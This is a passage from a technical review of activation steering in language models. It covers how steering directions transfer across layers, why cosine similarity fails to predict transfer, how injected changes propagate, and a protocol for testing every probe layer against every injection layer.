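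Ye and colleagues varied the source layer, injection layer and strength separately, so their experiments included directions copied to other layers. But they compare the best score from each set of combinations. These scores measure how much steering each source can achieve, not how the effect changes as the two layers move apart. Every source had the same choice of layers, so the difference between token positions isn't just the result of an unlucky choice of layer. Comparisons of directions across layers should therefore use the same token position, and ideally be repeated with activations from just before the answer.

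### How similar directions are across layers

A less compute-intensive way to predict whether copying will work is to calculate the cosine similarity between the directions at two layers. Panickssery and colleagues did this for vectors representing myopic reward, a preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. In both sizes of Llama 2 they tested, the similarity fell as the layers moved further apart, but more slowly in the second half of the model. They suggest that the representation converges once the model has extracted the information needed to describe an abstract concept.

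Other directions change less evenly. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), persona directions changed gradually in the early layers, shifted abruptly after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B), and then stayed stable to the final layer. Attention at that layer apparently writes most of the persona direction into the residual stream. Steering the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks strongly amplified the traits only at these attention layers (or, for hallucination in Qwen, at layer 19). If similarity between layers' directions were enough for a copied direction to steer the model, copying the residual-stream direction between layers after the shift should work well, but copying it across the shift should be much less reliable.

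In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to follow gradually changing features through the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They matched each feature to the one in the preceding layer with the highest cosine similarity, then repeated this layer by layer, because the meanings of features change too much for direct matching between distant layers. After layer 18, fewer new features appeared and most carried over from the preceding layer, which fits the slower change in the second half of Llama 2.

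Cosine similarity between features one layer apart did reflect a causal connection. Laptev and colleagues switched off a feature's closest match among its possible predecessors and checked whether the feature itself switched off. It did so much more often than when they switched off a feature chosen at random from the five closest matches. However, they tested removing a feature that was already active, whereas steering often adds one that was absent.

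They also used the matched features to steer. To suppress scientific topics, they started with ten features from layers 3 to 24 and added related features found by tracing these through the model. They then weakened the features at one layer or at all layers up to that point. Intervening at several layers gave the best combination of avoiding the topic and keeping the text coherent. When they promoted a topic instead, intervening at several layers usually strengthened it but could make the text less coherent.

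This approach uses a separate matching feature at each layer, so it is closer to steering each layer with its own direction than to copying one direction across layers. Intervening at several layers also changed more features in total, so the advantage may come partly from a stronger overall intervention. Adding the original feature's direction at the same layers, with the same total strength, would show whether finding a new match at each layer helps.

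### Why cosine similarity does not predict transfer

A direction copied to another layer may fail to work even if it is very similar to the direction found there. In Llama 2, the directions changed less from one layer to the next in the second half of the model, where the vector from layer 13 lost most of its effect. This suggests that the later layers had stopped using the direction, but it isn't conclusive, because layer 13 is in the first half. Its vector could already differ substantially from those at later layers, even if the later ones closely resemble each other.

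A small calculation shows what the cosine leaves out. Let $g$ be the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the stream at the receiving layer, so that a small injection $v$ changes the behaviour by about $g^{\top}v$. Let $v_j$ be that layer's own direction and $v_i$ the copied one, both of length one, with cosine $c$. The copied direction consists of a part along $v_j$ and a part along some unit vector $u$ at right angles to it:

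$$v_i = c\,v_j + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$$

The transfer ratio is then

$$\frac{g^{\top}v_i}{g^{\top}v_j} = c + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\frac{g^{\top}u}{g^{\top}v_j}$$

The transfer ratio equals the cosine only if $u$ has no effect on the behaviour. If the layer's own direction has a cosine of 0.2 with $g$, a copied direction with $c = 0.9$ could have a transfer ratio anywhere from about −1.2 to 3.0, depending on $u$. If $u$ were random in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it would typically change the ratio by only about 0.03. The cosine is a good guide when two directions differ only by noise, but can be badly misleading when the layers in between have changed the direction systematically. In the two-coordinate example, the cosine is 0.71 but the transfer ratio is zero.

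Directions with low similarity can still have similar effects. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and steered them to mention the cue in their written reasoning. This worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, where the share of responses mentioning the professor rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

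Nguyen and colleagues took their vector for MMLU from layer 10 and their vector for BBH, a set of reasoning problems, from layer 3. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.04, yet the BBH vector also steered the model on MMLU. But they injected each vector at its own layer, so they did not test copying. The layers between 3 and 10 could have turned the BBH vector into something much closer to the MMLU vector. A similar process may explain why vectors trained at most layers in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) produced similar changes at the final layer.

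A comparison within one layer avoids this problem. Nguyen and colleagues built some vectors from differences between average activations and others by directly optimising the model to produce suitable text. The two kinds of vector were almost perpendicular at the layer chosen for each model, with cosines between −0.04 and 0.04. On MMLU, all four construction methods raised the share of Gemma-3 12B responses that mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points.

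The evidence has a gap because those cosines come from GPQA, a harder set of science questions, rather than MMLU. On GPQA, the mean-difference vector raised the share by only 6 points, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 9, so similar effects could mean that none of the vectors did much. Methods that gave perpendicular vectors on GPQA probably didn't give nearly identical ones on MMLU, and calculating the cosines for the MMLU vectors would show whether they did.

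In the same experiments, some vectors were similar across layers but had little effect on the model's responses. In Gemma-3 4B, the MMLU vector from layer 14 had a cosine of 0.92 with a vector from layer 15 based on all three sets of questions, but steering with the model's vectors barely changed how often it mentioned the professor on any set. In Gemma-3 12B, the professor vector from layer 15 had a cosine of 0.82 with a layer-41 vector for a different cue, an unethical insider tip. On GPQA, the professor vector raised the share of responses mentioning the professor by 6 percentage points, and the insider-tip vector raised the share mentioning the tip by 18. These two vectors differ in cue as well as layer, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the layer-15 vector were injected at layer 41.

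## How far an injected change travels through later layers

The vector from layer 13 could steer Llama 2 when injected at an earlier layer only if some effect of the injection lasted until the layers that use it. An experimenter can check this by injecting a vector once and comparing the residual stream at every later layer with that of an unsteered run on the same text.

### Which layers and tokens a change can reach

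In a single pass through a transformer, the residual stream at a given layer and token depends only on the layer below, at that token and the tokens before it. A vector added at layer 10 therefore changes later layers at the same token directly, and later layers at later tokens through attention. It cannot change layers 1 to 9 at any token, so on a fixed transcript, a layer-5 probe gives the same reading with or without the injection.

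When the model generates its own reply, the injection can also change the words in that reply, which then pass through every layer, starting with the first. A probe at layer 5 may give a higher sycophancy reading, but only because the words are more sycophantic. If the experimenter feeds the same reply to the unsteered model, the layer-5 readings will be identical.

A change at an earlier token can affect the next word only if attention in a later layer carries it to the position where the model predicts that word. Injecting the change after the last attention block therefore has no effect on that prediction. In practice, injection can stop working at a much earlier layer, as it did for the image tokens in *Line of Sight*.

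In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how a change injected at some tokens spreads to others in a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Oskin added a vector at 10% of tokens, scaled to a tenth of the residual stream's median norm. At the end of the model, the median change at the other tokens was 40% as large as at the injected tokens when the vector was added before the first layer, and 4% as large when it was added before the last.

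A change that spreads to later tokens may still not affect the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept vector into Qwen-32B only during the first turn of a conversation. They then tested whether the model could report the injection in the second turn, which required attending to the earlier tokens. The model almost never reported it, although the logit lens showed signs of detection in the middle layers. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

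### What remains of the injected vector

Every layer adds its output to the stream, so we can write the change at a later layer $k$ as the injected vector $d$ plus the response of the layers in between. At the token that received the injection at layer $j$,

$$\Delta h_k = d + \sum_{l=j+1}^{k}\left[F_l(h'_{l-1}) - F_l(h_{l-1})\right]$$

where $h'$ is the steered stream and $h$ the unsteered one. The vector disappears only if the response includes an equal push in the opposite direction. Otherwise it is still there, perhaps alongside a much larger response.

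Oskin injected vectors before layer 3 and measured the cosine similarity between the original vector and the resulting change at later layers. It was 0.89 after one layer, 0.70 after three and 0.25 after nine. A cosine of 0.25 would also result if the vector were intact and later layers had added a response almost four times as long at right angles to it, so the figure does not show that three-quarters of the vector had gone.

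A fitted map did not predict the change well either. Oskin fitted rotations between the residual streams at successive layers and applied them to the injected vector. Three layers after the injection, the change had a cosine of 0.60 with the rotated vector, compared with 0.70 with the original. At distant layers, most of the change was in a direction that neither vector predicted.

Random vectors, which the model is unlikely to use, kept their direction best. Vectors along which the model's own activations vary most kept it worst at seven of the eight depths tested. In the final layer, vectors that favour a particular output word lost some alignment with their original direction, while the other kinds became better aligned. Oskin explains this loss by suggesting that the final layer responds to these word directions and uses them up. A vector may therefore steer the model even if its direction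 changes a lot in later layers, and may have no effect even if it arrives intact.

Oskin also measured what fraction of each change's length lay within the 64 directions that account for most of the variation in the model's output weights. For a random change, the fraction would be 0.29. For word directions, it rose from 0.27 for early injections to 0.43 for late ones. For every other kind of vector, it stayed between 0.23 and 0.30 at every depth. These other vectors therefore had no more direct influence on the output than a random change would, and needed some later component to respond to them.

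Oskin built an attention head that marked the presence of a token by writing a vector to the residual stream, and a feed-forward unit two layers higher that responded to the mark. Together they made an edit take effect only where the token had occurred earlier in the text. A random direction could carry the signal because nothing else in the model responded to it. Oskin also activated a unit that the model had learned in training by intervening two layers below it, and 86% of the effect on the output passed through that unit. These circuits are small and deliberately built, but they show how a vector can remain in the stream with little effect until a later component responds to it.

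### An effect that faded within a few layers

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) report an injection whose effect did seem to vanish. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate the story from 0 to 10 on happiness, sadness, anger and other emotions. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from activations at the last token of the story so far, without the question in the prompt. At layer 9, which was close to the best layer, the probes' typical error was 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale.

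The steering experiments added the probes' weight vectors to the residual stream. Injecting the happiness vector at layer 8 alone changed the probe's reading at that layer, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's ratings did not move. With injection at layers 7 to 14, the change persisted to the output and the ratings moved too.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a disturbance to earlier parts. In the equation above, the later layers would add roughly $-d$. But the evidence for self-repair is the fading probe readings, which could have other causes.

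Each layer had its own probe. Adding a probe's weight vector always raises that probe's reading, whether or not the model uses the direction. The layer-12 probe has different weights, so its reading may not rise even if the layer-8 vector reaches it intact. Each probe's weights partly serve to cancel noise at its own layer, so they could differ considerably between layers that represent happiness in much the same way. If the two probes' weight vectors were equally large and had a cosine of 0.1, the vector would raise the layer-12 reading by only a tenth as much as the layer-8 reading, even if the layers in between did nothing to counteract it.

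Projecting the change at each later layer onto the original layer-8 vector would help show whether later layers cancel the vector. The projection would stay near its starting value if they preserved the vector and fall towards zero if they cancelled it. Repeating the measurement with random vectors would show whether the model cancels disturbances in general. In Oskin's much smaller model, random vectors were the best preserved, which counts against such a general tendency.

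Growth in the residual stream's norm could also weaken the readings, because a probe trained on larger activations needs smaller weights, so a vector of fixed size moves the probe's score less. But at the growth rate measured in GPT2-XL, five layers would cut the reading by only about a fifth. The norm would have to grow much faster in Llama to explain the disappearance.

A more likely explanation is that later layers made little use of the probe's direction. In the same experiments, a mean difference injected at a single layer did steer the model, and a mechanism that corrected disturbances in general should have corrected that one too. The result also fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that directions near the best probe often steer much less than the mean difference at the same layer. The comparison between the two injections is imperfect, because Bigelow and colleagues scaled the probe's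 weights to length one but not the mean difference, so the injections may have differed in size.

Self-repair could still have played a part if it corrected some injected changes but not others. Later layers might recompute the story's mood from its words and replace an injected value that conflicts with the result. The mean difference might avoid this by changing several related features at once, as a happier story would.

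### How later layers turn one change into another

A probe for the injected concept can also stop detecting a change that still affects the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced such a case through Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. The experimenters injected vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread, mostly at layer 37. They told the model that an injection was possible and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The model reported about 39% of the injections and made no false reports in control trials.

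To find the layers responsible for detection, the researchers replaced the output of the feed-forward block at each later layer with its average from unsteered runs. Detection fell the most, to 24.2%, when they replaced the output at layer 45. Layer 45 was also the most important layer when they injected at layer 29 instead, so its role did not depend on a fixed distance from the injection. It was also the only layer whose steered feed-forward output raised detection when copied into an unsteered run.

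The experimenters then looked for individual features with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block using more interpretable parts. Features that became more active with stronger injections were most common at layer 38, just after the injection. Some were specific to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept was granite. These features suppressed others in layers 45 to 61 that normally make the model answer "No".

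Returning the most important "No" features to their unsteered levels cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their steered levels in an unsteered run raised detection to as much as 25.1%, even though nothing had been injected. There were hundreds of thousands of candidate early features, and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. But removing all the early features linked to one major "No" feature roughly doubled that feature's activity, which supports the proposed order of events.

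By layer 45, injecting the bread vector has made a feature that promotes "No" less active, among other effects. Vectors for very different concepts also do this, and a probe for bread would probably not detect it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect steering and found that injected vectors gradually rotated towards a shared detection direction.

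The information that identifies the concept travels largely separately from the detection signal. When the experimenters started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and this fell only to 46.2% after they restored the "No" features. Detection was best for injections in the middle of the model, while naming the concept improved with injections towards the end. A late injection can directly raise the score of the word "bread", but may come too late to suppress the features that produce "No".

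### Vectors trained at a single layer

If later layers transform what they receive, vectors at different depths might produce the same behaviour without resembling each other. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested this for mathematical reasoning. The experimenters froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector at one layer, rewarding correct answers. They repeated this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

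In Qwen, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, average accuracy on six sets of maths problems was 14.3% without steering. With a trained vector, it was between 35% and 40% at every layer except 23, 24 and 27, the last. One possible reason for the similar results is that a vector injected early turns into the one that training would have found at a later layer. The experimenters checked this by comparing the change that arrived at each later layer with the vector trained there. For an injection at layer 14, the cosine was 0.53 at layer 15, 0.37 at layer 16 and only 0.11 at layer 20. In Llama, the corresponding cosine was 0.29 after one layer.

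Injections at different layers nevertheless caused similar changes by the end of the model. At Qwen's final layer, the average changes from any two injection layers had a cosine of at least 0.75, except that the change from injecting at the last layer had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. The similar changes formed two groups, one from injections at layers 0 to 17 and the other from injections at layers 18 to 26. The changes also varied somewhat between tokens. For an injection at layer 0, the change at a single token had an average cosine of 0.57 with the mean change at the final layer, after falling to 0.31 two layers earlier.

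Perpendicular vectors can sometimes have the same effect, so a low cosine with the local vector does not by itself show that an early injection works differently. The experimenters therefore trained more vectors at layers 14 and 15, each perpendicular to the ones already found there. Accuracy fell with every additional vector. They conclude that steering at an early layer does not simply reproduce a later layer's vector and that different layers rely on different mechanisms.

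The conclusion is plausible, but the test does not fully support it. Cosine ignores length, so a change five times as long as the local vector, with a cosine of 0.2, would have a component equal to the full local vector. Measuring the change's length along the local vector could rule this out. The extra vectors were also fixed, whereas the change from an earlier injection varies from token to token and can have effects that no fixed vector at layer 15 can produce.

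Another experiment separates an injected vector's direct effect on the output from a later layer's response to it. The vector trained at Qwen's second-to-last layer raised accuracy to 36.9%. When the experimenters added the same vector after the last layer instead, so that it bypassed that layer, it did about as well as the last layer's own vector, which reached 29.4%. On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the gain came from the direct effect and one-third from the last layer's response. In Llama, the direct effect accounted for only about a third. The experiment also tests copying a direction one layer later. The transfer ratio was close to 1 in both models, even though the copied vector had less effect than at its own layer.

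In Qwen, the last layer's own vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of the prompt, with no steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The last layer's effect probably looked so different from the rest because an earlier injection can change the reasoning as well as the opening word.

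An effect can be lost at a single step, as at layers 23 and 24, where accuracy was only about 21%. The experimenters traced the loss at layer 24 to the LayerNorm at the start of layer 25, because a vector trained just after that LayerNorm did almost as well as one trained at layer 25's output. But the residual stream also carries the layer-24 vector around the LayerNorm, so it is unclear whether the LayerNorm's rescaling weakened the vector or caused layer 25 to counteract it.

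### One injection or several

Steering at several layers could overcome fading by renewing the change at each layer, but it also makes the total change larger. If the eight vectors in *Stories in Space* were equally long and later layers didn't alter them, their sum would be eight times as long as one vector if they all pointed in the same direction, and about 2.8 times as long if they were all perpendicular to one another. The success of the eight-layer injection therefore doesn't show that self-repair counteracted the single-layer injection, which may only have been too weak.

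A fair comparison would have to hold the total constant and vary the position of the single injection. The table shows how much would remain just after layer 14 if all the vectors pointed the same way and either did not fade or shrank by half at each layer.

| Injection, total size 8 | No fading | Half lost per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Size 1 at each of layers 7–14 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Size 8 at layer 7 | 8 | 0.06 |
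| Size 8 at layer 14 | 8 | 8 |

If the change fades, the spread-out injection leaves about 32 times as much of it as the single early injection, but the single late injection leaves the most. An experimenter who compared only layer 7 with layers 7 to 14 might credit the number of injections for an advantage that came from injecting closer to the output. The late injection might still steer less if the layers that use the concept come before layer 14. A single injection of size 8 could also make the text incoherent, so the comparison should cover several total injection sizes.

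Neither Bigelow and colleagues nor *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, in its four-layer emotion injection, reported a comparison at equal total strength. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* did not equalize total strength either, but training could choose the best size for each vector, so the single-layer vectors were less likely to be too weak. With randomly sampled answers, vectors trained together at all layers of Qwen reached 42.9%, compared with 40.1% for the best single layer. When the model always chose its most likely next token, the best single layer scored higher than the full set, at 43.9% compared with 42.6% in Qwen and 26.6% compared with 25.8% in Llama.

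These results show that one injection, even in the middle of the model, can be enough for a change to reach the output if the vector has been trained to suit the later layers. They aren't evidence that injecting at one layer is better than injecting at many, because picking the best of about 30 layers by test score slightly inflates the single vectors' scores.

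## What a probe-by-injection matrix can show

Copying one layer's direction to other layers doesn't show whether directions from elsewhere in the model would behave the same way. A probe-by-injection matrix tests every layer's direction at every layer. Each row is a probe layer and each column an injection layer. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in behaviour when the experimenter adds the direction from layer $i$ at layer $j$:

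$$M_{ij} = B(\text{add } \alpha_j \hat v_i \text{ at layer } j) - B(\text{no steering})$$

Here $B$ is the measure of behaviour, such as the average probability of the sycophantic answer, $\hat v_i$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha_j$ is the injection strength at layer $j$.

Injecting each layer's direction at that same layer fills the diagonal of the matrix. The layer sweeps by Panickssery and colleagues, by Raj and in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* do this, so each fills all or part of the diagonal for its model. Injecting the layer-13 vector at other layers of Llama 2 fills one row. In a 32-layer model, the diagonal and one row cover only 63 of the 1,024 cells.

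### Training a probe at one layer and testing it at another

A second kind of matrix also has layers on both axes but involves no steering. The experimenter trains a probe at layer $i$ and tests it on activations from layer $j$. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, describe the same design for brain recordings, training a classifier on the activity at each moment of a task and testing it at every other moment.

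In simulations, a single lasting pattern of activity gave a square of high scores, while a chain of brief patterns gave a narrow band along the diagonal. A pattern that faded and later returned gave a separate patch away from the diagonal. The scores on the diagonal were not enough to distinguish the three cases. Similarly, a steering sweep that injects each direction only at the layer where it was found cannot show whether the model uses one direction at many layers or a new one at each.

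Brain recordings show both a band and a square. In *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes* (King, Gramfort and colleagues, 2014), a local change in a series of sounds produced a sequence of short-lived patterns (a band), while an unexpected sequence of five sounds produced a state that lasted several hundred milliseconds (a square). In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, classifiers did not transfer between two peaks, at about 120 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, but there was some evidence of transfer from the first peak to a later period, from 350 to 500 milliseconds.

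Language models also vary in how well probes transfer between layers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), probes that read numbers from one layer of a small Llama model worked at nearly all the others. Across six models, probes trained on every layer but one were close to 100% accurate at the omitted layer. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) tested probes that predict whether a prompt will get past a model's safety training. It found a band instead, with accuracy falling smoothly as the training and test layers moved apart.

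The jailbreak probes were also more accurate at layers after their own than at layers before it. This may only be because deeper activations are easier to classify, since accuracy generally rose with depth. Accuracy can also fall because the scores have shifted past the probe's threshold, even if the direction still separates the classes. King and Dehaene recommend AUROC for this reason.

A band in this kind of matrix can appear even if the concept's direction is the same at every layer. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* notes that failed transfer indicates a different format only if the noise is stable. Suppose the mean difference between the classes is $(1, 0)$ at two layers, and both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each class, but their covariance is 0.9 at one layer and −0.9 at the other. The best probes are proportional to $(1, -0.9)$ and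 $(1, 0.9)$, which have a cosine of 0.10. Moving either probe to the other layer lowers its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.65.

If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, a unit step along either probe direction moves the model by 0.74 at both layers. The probe matrix would therefore have a band even though the matrix of steering effects is uniform. Conversely, in the earlier two-coordinate example, the probe $(1, 0)$ predicts the user's preference equally well at layers $i$ and $j$, but adding it at layer $j$ has no effect.

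A third matrix records how an injection at layer $j$ changes the activations at layer $k$. On a fixed text, the cells where $k$ is earlier than $j$ are all zero. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured cells where $k$ is later than $j$ when it compared the change arriving at each later layer with the vector trained there. These cells can show whether a change reaches layer $k$, but not whether the model's answer depends on that change.

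### Experiments away from the diagonal

Ye and colleagues nearly produced a coarse steering matrix. For most of their methods, they tested four source layers with four injection layers, or 16 combinations for each target behaviour, but published only the best score. All 16 scores would show whether the best injection layer depended on the source layer.

Other experiments fill only one cell of the matrix because of the tools available. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder trained at layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B but injected its features at layer 33. The paper reports that injecting at layer 33 gave higher-quality results and a clearer view of the model's resistance to steering, the subject of the study. This does not show that the features steered the model more strongly at that layer. The paper also notes that choosing the layer after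 seeing favourable outcomes could have introduced bias.

Some results are hard to place in the matrix because the probe layer is unclear. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B preferred. They offered the model two tasks, adding the probe's direction at the tokens of one and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. When they steered at layer 23, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99 as the strength went from −6% to 6% of the average activation norm. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

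Steering worked mainly at layers 17 to 26, but the probe generalised best at layer 32. The main text mentions a single preference vector and doesn't specify whether the sweep used a new probe at each layer. If it did, the results fill part of the matrix's diagonal and show a nine-layer gap between the best layers for reading and steering. If the vector always came from layer 32, the results fill part of a row and show that a layer-32 direction can steer the model when injected nine layers earlier. Papers should report both the layer where the probe was trained and the layer where its direction was injected for every steering result.

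### A three-layer example

Suppose a model has three layers, and injecting each layer's own direction changes the behaviour by 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. These are the layers' sensitivities, $s_j$. The overlap $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between the directions from layers $i$ and $j$. It is 0.6 for layers 1 and 2, 0.3 for layers 1 and 3, and 0.7 for layers 2 and 3. If a copied direction works only through its overlap with the receiving layer's own direction, then

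$$M_{ij} = s_j\,c_{ij}$$

which gives this matrix:

| | Injected at layer 1 | Injected at layer 2 | Injected at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from layer 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Direction from layer 2 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Direction from layer 3 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The largest entry in each column is on the diagonal, so the best direction to inject at any layer is that layer's own. But every direction works best when injected at layer 2, where the layer-3 direction has 5.6 times as much effect as at layer 3. An experimenter who tested only the layer-3 direction could find that it works best at layer 2, but not that layer 2's own direction works better there.

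Dividing each column by its diagonal entry gives the transfer ratios:

| | Injected at layer 1 | Injected at layer 2 | Injected at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from layer 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Direction from layer 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Direction from layer 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The division cancels the sensitivities and leaves the overlaps. Injecting the layer-3 direction at layer 2 therefore loses 30% of the effect available at layer 2, although this entry is the strongest in its row.

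The ratios are symmetric because the example assumes that only the overlap matters. In the two-coordinate example, the layers' own directions have a cosine of 0.71, but the transfer ratio is 0 from layer $i$ to layer $j$ and 1.41 from layer $j$ to layer $i$. So comparing $T_{ij}$ with $T_{ji}$, where $T$ is the matrix of transfer ratios, is a simple test of the multiplication rule. A ratio above 1 also contradicts the rule, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The layer-13 vector in Llama 2 probably had ratios above 1 at some earlier layers.

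Experiments that steer one behaviour and measure another also suggest that overlap between directions is a weak predictor. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), significant side effects occurred at every level of similarity between directions. For injections at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, cosine similarity explained none of the variation in held-out effects. In one subset of the Gemma results, a similarity measure that adjusts for covariance explained 21–23% of the variation. Raj found that similarity between two behaviours' directions only modestly predicted how much steering one changed the other.

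Transfer ratios are unreliable where the layer's own direction has little effect. If every entry in the first table had a standard error of 0.03, the ratio of 0.7 at layer 2 would have a standard error of about 0.05, but the same ratio at layer 3 would have one of about 0.37. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) moved sentiment vectors between separately fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested feed-forward blocks at three layers. It reports transfer only at layer 14 because the receiving model's own vector had no consistently detectable effect at the other two. It treats the receiving model's vector as a reference, not an upper limit, since a transferred vector might do better.

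### Patterns in the matrix

A band along the diagonal would suggest that the concept's direction changes gradually across layers, so that each direction works only near its own layer. But a band can also appear when the direction never changes, if the experimenter injects vectors at their raw size. If the vectors grow with the residual stream, they would be too large when injected at earlier layers and too small at later ones. A band caused only by this mismatch should disappear when every vector injected at a layer has the same length.

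In the three-layer example, the column for layer 2 forms a vertical stripe. A stripe suggests that the model is especially responsive to injection at one layer and that directions from many layers share the component it responds to. It could also mean that almost any disturbance at that layer changes the answer, in which case random vectors should produce the stripe too.

A uniform row, in which one direction steers about equally well from every injection layer, can arise even if the layers represent the concept differently. The residual stream may carry the vector from early layers to a later one that uses it. If the direction favours a particular output word, it can also act on the final projection without any layer using the concept. Subtracting the vector again a few layers after each injection would show how much of the effect depends on the vector being carried past that point.

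Separate blocks appear when directions transfer within a group of layers but not between groups. The model might change how it represents the concept from one block to the next, as may happen with the persona directions in *Steering at the Source*. Alternatively, the model may not yet represent the concept in the early block, in which case directions found there are mostly noise and the early rows should be weak even on the diagonal. If the model has finished using the concept by the late block, the late columns should be weak for directions from every layer, including their own.

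Averaging over concepts can blur these patterns. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the layers where steering works depend strongly on the concept, so testing all concepts at a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable. If several concepts each have a narrow stripe at a different layer, their average will look like one broad stripe. In King and Dehaene's simulations, variation in the timing of brain activity similarly smooths the matrix in both directions. An experimenter should therefore inspect each concept's matrix before averaging.

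A useful summary of the matrix compares the average number of layers at which each direction works (the rows) with the number at which own-layer steering works (the diagonal). If own-layer steering works at 20 layers but each direction works at only four, the model probably uses several directions in turn. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* makes the equivalent comparison over time, between how long each classifier keeps working and how long classifiers trained and tested at the same moment can read the information.

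### A protocol for filling the matrix

Before computing any directions, the experimenter should divide the examples into three sets: one for building directions, one for choosing layers and strengths, and one for the final results. Raj split the sycophancy questions into sets of 900, 300 and 300, and changed no settings after seeing the final set. Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 using 50 pairs of tasks and measured the effect on 150 separately sampled pairs, though 38 of these included a task from the first set.

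At each layer, the experimenter computes a probe direction and a mean-difference direction from the same examples and token position. If the probe directions fail to steer the model where the mean-difference directions succeed, the probe's adjustment for covariance is a more likely cause than the change of layer. Testing directions that are carried between layers, rather than copied unchanged, would help explain failures. If a carried direction steers the model where the copied one fails, the layers in between have probably changed how the model represents the concept.

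All directions injected at the same layer should have the same length, such as a fixed fraction of the activation's norm, so that the transfer ratios compare directions fairly. SteerCheck instead matches the side effect on neutral text. This would allow larger pushes where the model is less sensitive, so it could remove a vertical stripe caused by general sensitivity. Trying both methods on a few columns would show whether a stripe depends on the method.

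Each cell should also be tested at several strengths, both positive and negative. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, strong negative steering completely controlled the choice, but positive steering gave only a small boost. They suspect the boost was small because the model already valued most such tasks highly. A matrix built only from positive injections could therefore make a useful direction look ineffective.

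Random-direction controls take relatively little compute because a random vector has no probe layer, so one set of perhaps eight vectors per column is enough. Raj also built control directions from examples with shuffled labels. These should be a stricter test than random vectors because they tend to lie along directions in which real activations vary.

The experimenter should record fluency and performance on unrelated tasks in every cell. Otherwise the strongest cell may be the one that damages the model most. Raj chose settings that kept the estimated loss on three standard benchmarks within a limit, then tested them on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings that applied any steering still met the limit and shifted the behaviour as intended. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points.

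The experimenter can rebuild the directions from several random samples of examples to see how much the matrix depends on which examples are used. The table counts the settings needed for a 32-layer model with three samples and six strengths (three sizes, each positive and negative).

| Part of the experiment | Settings |
|---|---|
| Pairs of probe and injection layers | 1,024 |
| With two kinds of direction | 2,048 |
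| At six strengths | 12,288 |
| With three samples of examples | 36,864 |
| Eight random vectors at each injection layer, at six strengths | 1,536 |
| Total steered settings | 38,400 |

With 100 test prompts, this comes to 3.84 million steered runs. For a multiple-choice measure, each run is a single pass through the model, and the experimenter can roughly halve the computation by saving the activations below the injection layer. Generating free text takes much more computation. Testing every fourth layer would reduce the total to 2,688 settings, or about 269,000 runs, and the experimenter could then test the skipped layers around any interesting pattern.

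Gradients offer a much cheaper first estimate when the behaviour is the probability of a particular answer. A single forward and backward pass gives the gradient $g_j$ of that probability with respect to the stream at every layer. For small pushes,

$$M_{ij} \approx \alpha_j\, g_j^{\top}\hat v_i$$

so 100 prompts need only 100 forward and backward passes to estimate all 1,024 cells. Real injections at a sample of cells would show where the estimate breaks down at useful strengths.

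### Choosing the best of many cells

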